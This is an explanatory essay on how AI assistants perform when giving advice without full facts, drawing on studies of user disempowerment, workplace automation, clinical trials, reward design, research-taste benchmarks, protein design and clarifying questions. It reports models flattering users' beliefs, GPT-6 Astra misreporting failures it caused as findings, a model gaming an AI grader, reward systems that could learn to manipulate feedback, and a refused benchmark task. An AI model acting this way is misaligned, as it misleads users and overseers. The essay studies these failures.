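Outside trials, researchers can read what people write to an assistant but usually can't see what they do next. Sharma and colleagues searched their sample for conversations that might lead someone to believe something false, adopt the model's moral judgement in place of their own, or let it make personal decisions for them. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

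Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the model might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But that average includes many conversations about programming. Less than 1 per cent of software development conversations showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about health and 5 per cent of those about society.

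In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were romantically interested in. The assistant wrote complete messages, including the emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending. Some users came back to say they regretted sending them. One such message, in the researchers' summary, was "it wasn't me".

The model most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, and next most often by being too precise about something nobody could know. The distortions were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. The model had only the user's account of that person, just as it had only one side of the quarrel about the house. In such cases, it is usually sensible for the model to say that it can't tell.

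Users didn't seem to mind. Among the conversations they rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that trained a model on these ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers also found that a preference model, a network that scores answers during post-training, sometimes favoured the riskier reply even though its developers had trained it to value helpful, honest and harmless answers.

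The study measures risk much better than harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, it found signs that people had adopted or acted on a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent, signs that they had taken actions they regretted. Both figures are probably too low, since most people who regret taking advice don't return to the chat to say so. The ratings also have a wide margin of error. Claude's were within one level of a human's over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes the product they studied.

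### When the model does the work itself

The failures so far could partly be due to the people using the advice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research projects. The models had to find the context they needed, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the criteria on average in the October round. It counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard for employees. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable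 5.1 could usually do it.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. No user had left anything out, and Astra had set the limit itself, so it had the information it needed to explain the failures correctly. An assistant advising a restaurant owner could make the same kind of mistake even with a complete set of accounts.

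These results reflect one organisation's tasks and preferences. The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that needed judgement, and most requests for personal advice are more like the open-ended work.

### What separates the trials with good results

The five trials with people differ in where the model got its facts and in how close the researchers came to measuring real-world outcomes.

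| Trial | Source of the model's facts | What researchers measured | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scenarios, Britain | Participants retelling a scenario | Correct condition and next step | No better than other sources |
| Small businesses, Kenya | The owners | Revenue and profit | No clear average effect |
| Penda clinics, first study | Clinicians' notes | Doctors' ratings of the notes | Fewer errors |
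| Clinics in Kano, Nigeria | Health workers' notes | Ratings by doctors who saw the patient, and laboratory tests | Little or none |
| Penda clinics, second trial | Clinicians' notes | Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference |

The benefits were clearest when doctors rated notes without examining the patients. In Kano, doctors who only read the notes saw an improvement that the examining doctors mostly didn't. Advice that makes a record more complete can therefore look more useful than it is. The lack of a measurable benefit to patients is weaker evidence against the advice, because most people who visit a clinic with a minor illness recover whatever the clinician does.

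The British and Nigerian trials seem to differ on how much it helps to give a model the missing facts. When the British researchers gave the models the scenario directly, the models named the right condition 95 per cent of the time. When the Nigerian researchers gave the model a doctor's record of the symptoms, its advice improved only slightly. The models may have differed in ability, but the material also differed. Like most written cases, the scenarios included the facts that lead to the answer. The patients in Kano did not come with a known answer, and the doctor may have noticed things about them that weren't in the record.

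All five trials used models from 2025 or earlier, even though three of the papers came out in 2026. The second Penda trial stopped enrolling patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper eleven months later. Epoch published results for Claude Fable 5.2 within weeks of its first report, which covered the previous version. Tests of models alone will probably always be more up to date than tests of people using them. The newest models may know more medicine than GPT-4o did, but the trials provide little evidence about whether people now give the models the right information, or whether a clinical officer seeing six patients an hour now acts on the alert.

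## What changes when models get results, current data or answers to questions

The models in the Oxford trial could name the right condition when they had the full scenario, but people often didn't know which symptoms to mention. Developers can narrow gaps like this by training a model on what happens after someone acts, letting it look up current information, or getting it to ask the user for missing facts.

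### Learning from what happens next

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued for learning from results in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They said that developers were using up the best human text, and that a system which imitates people will struggle to discover anything people don't already know. They expected future systems to act over months or years, observe the consequences and learn from them. One of their examples is a health assistant that uses data from a person's wearable devices to adjust its advice to their sleep and activity.

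Silver and Sutton still gave people's opinions a part in this, provided the opinions come after the result. Someone who has eaten a cake, for example, can report how it tasted instead of predicting that from the recipe. With enough such reports, a model might learn which instructions produce a good cake even if no baker had ever explained why, and so pick up some tacit knowledge that the recipes leave out.

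Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Silver and Sutton had not solved the problem of choosing the reward. A system rewarded for favourable reports could learn to influence those reports. Physical measurements have a similar weakness, since a health assistant could raise someone's daily step count by telling them to keep walking on an injured knee. Silver and Sutton suggested that user feedback could adjust which measurements count, but this works only if the user notices the problem and connects it to the advice.

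They also accepted that learning from the physical world takes time. A new drug still needs trials in people, however quickly a model designs it.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a lease

Mathematics has no such delay. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to read it. Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

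The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones, so a persuasive style doesn't help. Developers can use the same kind of check as a reward in training. A model can make a thousand attempts, most of them wrong, and the checker will identify the ones that work. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy, so the result also shows that a model can get well beyond its training text when a reliable check is available.

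Tests of computer code are less complete than proof checkers, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the programmer didn't think of. But tests are fast and use few resources, and a developer can repeat them as often as necessary.

Advice about a lease offers none of this. If a test takes ten minutes, a computer could run about 105,000 of them, one after another, in the two years it takes to find out whether a restaurant lasts that long. The owner may never report what happened, and she can't sign the lease again under the same conditions to see whether different advice would have worked better.

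One restaurant's result is also weak evidence of the advice's quality, because restaurants fail for many reasons. If better advice raised the share that survive from 60 to 65 per cent, a developer would need to follow about 1,470 restaurants that got the better advice and as many that didn't to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The developer could collect some results through follow-up messages, but the owners who reply may differ from those who don't, and the developer would have to keep records of people's finances.

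Somebody would also have to decide which results count. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) argues that "number-go-up tasks" suit AI because they have a numerical result that anyone can verify. But an adviser trained to maximise a number such as restaurants' profits might recommend opening seven days a week to someone who wanted to see more of her children.

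### Ratings reward approval

Without results, developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer. A common formula relates the scores r that a reward network gives to answers A and B to the probability that a rater will choose A:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answer A encourages the woman to take the premises, while B asks about the rent and warns her about the risks. If 70 per cent of raters prefer A, the network fits their choices by scoring A about 0.85 higher than B. Further training then makes answers like A more likely. The gap would be the same even if every restaurant in the sample later closed, because the formula has no term for what happened next.

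Approval is still useful because raters can recognise a rude or confusing answer, and experts can catch factual errors in their own field. However, conversations in Anthropic's study that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions got more thumbs-up ratings than average, so people can approve of answers that don't lead to good outcomes.

Replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove the difference. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly. This is a commentator's impression soon after the model's release, not an experiment, but it fits what one would expect if a model trained mostly on tasks with definite answers received a vague request.

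### Experiments with measured results

An experiment in AI research can take hours, but it usually produces a number at the end. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose such experiments, using eight tasks on subjects such as selecting data for pretraining and predicting people's preferences. The model under test described an experiment in words. A separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. The first model then chose the next experiment, and continued until it had used 40 hours of computing or five days had passed.

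The final score came from data that the model under test could not see. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experienced researchers, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They measured efficiency by the computing time needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. When their final scores differed, the researchers compared the time each took to reach the lower score.

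Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. Its attempts cost an average of $282, including the coding model and the chip. The experts' attempts cost an average of $9,123, presumably mostly for salary.

People still did some things better than the models. In the strongest human attempts, they first measured how much a score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A restaurant owner would make the same mistake by crediting a new menu for one good Saturday.

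Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality in 540 of the models' final submissions. They found many combinations of published methods and some modifications, but no newly invented components. They found none in the human submissions either. The test therefore measures skill at improving a solution by trial and error, which is mostly what the experts did too.

To find out how much the models relied on the score, the researchers ran four of the tasks without showing the model its scores or how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The experts had access to the score, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who didn't.

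Without a score, both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and these tests often predicted the final score poorly. An assistant can't build even this kind of test for most personal decisions. If a user asks about a lease, for example, the assistant has no set of similar leases with known outcomes.

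The models could not have replaced the experiments with predictions either. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier attempts. Simply repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation meant that no method could get below about 0.21. The models closed half of the gap between those two errors. Even an adviser that chooses good experiments can therefore learn a lot by running them.

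### Proposals with no measured results

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested research judgement without running experiments. They used a model to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. Models then chose the better proposal from each of 92 pairs, with the researchers' preferences as the correct answers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

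Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68 per cent among the preferences they were highly confident in, and to 77 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The models judged the proposals without discussing them with anyone.

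Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. It did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 were among the same 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well a proposal answers the question it was written for.

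Newer models did not improve on this result. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, she reported that Astra did worse than guessing and two other new models scored near chance. With 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50 per cent may be bad luck.

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which experiment to run next | Which of two proposals is better |
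| Results seen before the final answer | Yes, after each experiment | None |
| Standard | Score on hidden data | Researchers' preferences |
| People's performance | Best expert attempt on each task | Agreement between researchers |
| Size | 8 tasks | 92 pairs |
| Best model in the original test | 2.3 times as efficient as the experts | 60 per cent, against 77 for people |

Claude Opus 5 took both tests. It was about level with the best human attempts on the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn give a separate figure, but near chance on TASTE. This fits the idea that models do well when they can try something and see the result, but the tests differ in too many other ways to prove it. In TasteVal, a model had days to improve an answer to a problem someone else had chosen, whereas in TASTE it had to judge which project was worth doing. The experiment that withheld the score is better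 evidence because it changed little else, and it found a large but uncertain effect.

TASTE also can't show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. A model would have lost marks for preferring an unfashionable idea, even if the idea would have worked. The researchers' preferences are another form of approval, though from people who know the subject.

Two later tests suggest that choosing a question is a separate difficulty. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers on broad directions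 but did far worse on specific approaches. This comparison again rewards a model for predicting what people will write, so an excellent idea that nobody published would count as a failure.

People who ask for advice have often already decided which question to ask. If a woman asks whether to take the premises on Mill Street for a restaurant, a good adviser might suggest that she first ask herself whether she wants to run a restaurant at all.

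### Proteins that had to bind

Biologists have to make a molecule and test it, because they can't check a design by reasoning alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes tests of proteins meant to attach to five particular targets, an early step in developing some medicines. The tests showed evidence of binding for all five.

According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of the proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and selected candidates for laboratory testing. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19 per cent. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they can be compared only roughly.

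Redesigning existing molecules was easier. When GPT-6 models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) bound. Of 272 new versions of fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 bound. The laboratory could measure both the 70 per cent and the earlier 11 per cent success rates, but someone reading the designs could not have identified the failures.

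A success rate of 11 per cent is useful in a laboratory because researchers can try many designs at once. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, a single attempt would fail nearly nine times out of ten, but 20 attempts would produce at least one success about 90 per cent of the time. The woman can sign only one lease, so advice that worked 11 per cent of the time would be terrible for her.

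An earlier project also used results to choose the next experiment. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Scientific American reported that the system ran more than 36,000 tests in two months. It cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40 per cent compared with an earlier result from the Stanford University laboratory of Michael Jewett, who called the new result "a pretty big deal".

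This comes close to what Silver and Sutton had in mind, but it required robots, reagents and an outcome that a machine could measure quickly. The woman's nearest equivalent is the trial market stall. If she reported the takings, the model would have a result from her own cooking and customers. But running the stall would take several weekends, and she would still learn little about trade on a wet Tuesday in February.

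### What a search can correct

An assistant with web access can find out that the Bluebird Café closed in March, even if its training text contains nine old listings that show it as open. It can also look up the national rate of depression and use it to correct the inflated estimate for the man who had slept badly, without needing any new facts about him.

Official statistics help most with this kind of error because they are meant to cover every case or a representative sample. If the council records every restaurant that opens and closes, it no longer matters how many of them are reported elsewhere. But the figures still describe a category, which may be too broad or contain too few cases. A survival rate for the whole town includes takeaways on the high street, while a rate for twelve-table restaurants on side streets may be based on only four restaurants.

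A search can sometimes supply local knowledge too. If the council has published its plans for the bus stop, an assistant could find them even though the woman had never heard of them. But she didn't mention buses, so the assistant would have to think of looking.

A search only gives the model more descriptions, which it can still misread. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31 per cent of answers. Major inaccuracies, including outdated information, appeared in 20 per cent.

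Companies have since replaced the models behind those assistants, so the percentages may no longer hold. The broadcasters also have a stake in how AI companies use their reporting. The kinds of error are still informative. A link to an article can make an answer look better supported than it is, and users have to read the article to find a sourcing error.

Search can also make estimates worse, as it did overall in the small follow-up by Hobor and colleagues. Checking whether the source covers the same population, place and date as the question can help. This takes time, and the assistant may have to admit that the right figure doesn't exist.

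### When a question is worth asking

A search won't find the rent that the woman's agent quoted her on the phone, but the assistant can ask her for it. People often supply details when asked, as annotators did when told to include facts that captions normally omit.

A question is worth asking if the answer could change the recommendation. Let x be the missing fact, a the possible choices and U the value of a choice once x is known. The value of finding out x is then

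E[maxₐ U(a, x)] − maxₐ E[U(a, x)]

where E is the average over what x might turn out to be. The first term describes someone who learns x before choosing, and the second someone who has to choose without it.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the rent is low and she would gain 20,000 from the restaurant, and a 40 per cent chance that it is high and she would lose 40,000. If the assistant doesn't know the rent, it should advise against the lease, because signing has an expected loss of 4,000. If it asks, she can sign only if the rent is low, which gives her an expected gain of 12,000. Asking is therefore worth 12,000, and she needs only a few seconds to answer. Asking about the colour of the chairs is worth nothing, because no answer would change the advice.

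Models have had trouble identifying which question to ask when they lack information. Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested this in *QuestBench* (2025) by giving models problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact and having them select the question that would supply it. The leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time on logic and planning problems. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

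Simply instructing models to ask questions can make their answers worse. It reduced the quality of diagnoses in *MediQ* (2024), in which Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues turned medical exam questions into conversations that began with only basic details about the patient. Accuracy improved by about a fifth when the researchers added a better way to judge whether the model knew enough to stop asking, but it was still lower than when models had the complete record from the start.

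Models also have trouble using facts that arrive late. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell by 39 per cent compared with giving the full instructions at once. When the same pieces were put together in a single message, performance was about 95 per cent of the original, so the pieces contained enough information. The models tended to commit to an answer early and then failed to revise it.

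After a long exchange, users like the woman with the lease could take the simple precaution of putting all the facts in one new message and asking again. The finding comes from 2025 models and simulated users, so the benefit may now be smaller.

Training can improve how models handle a conversation. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Shirley Wu and colleagues simulated the rest of a conversation after each possible reply and rewarded replies that led to a better final result. The model could therefore be rewarded for asking a question instead of answering immediately. In a study with 201 people who worked with the model on documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and time spent fell by 10.4 per cent. Satisfaction is a form of approval, but the time saved shows that well-chosen questions need not slow people down.

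OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra uses context to fill routine gaps, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user's reply before consequential decisions. This is close to the rule in the formula, but a product description doesn't show how often the model follows it. In most of the studies above, someone had deliberately removed the missing fact, which makes it easier to identify than the facts missing from real requests.

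Answering questions takes effort and means giving up some privacy. If one user in twenty gave up at each question, only about 60 per cent would remain after ten. The woman may not want to type out her husband's doubts, and she may not know the answer to a sensible question about the street. She could find out, but only if the assistant explains why the answer matters.

### Admitting what the model cannot know

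In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or understand the wider situation, and treats this as a reason for caution when the stakes are high. Anthropic also asks Claude to say honestly how confident it is. But it lists needless caveats among the failures of an over-cautious assistant, so it doesn't want Claude to attach a warning to everything.

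The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, ranks possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a caveat makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong answer less harmful. A model can apply the ranking well only if it can partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but the ranges that models gave for health and personality statistics missed the truth more than half the time. The Spec also tells models to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of interrupting the user.

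When an AI system expresses doubt, it can change how much people rely on its answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with the system less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. Participants still relied on some wrong answers, and they were not making decisions about their own health.

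Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A page of qualifications could therefore leave a reader more confident in an answer than one sentence stating the doubt would.

A warning is also useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, and adds a warning to 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. Then 60 per cent of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of those without, so the user knows which answers to check. If it adds the warning to every answer, 20 per cent of the answers with a warning are wrong, which is the assistant's overall error rate.
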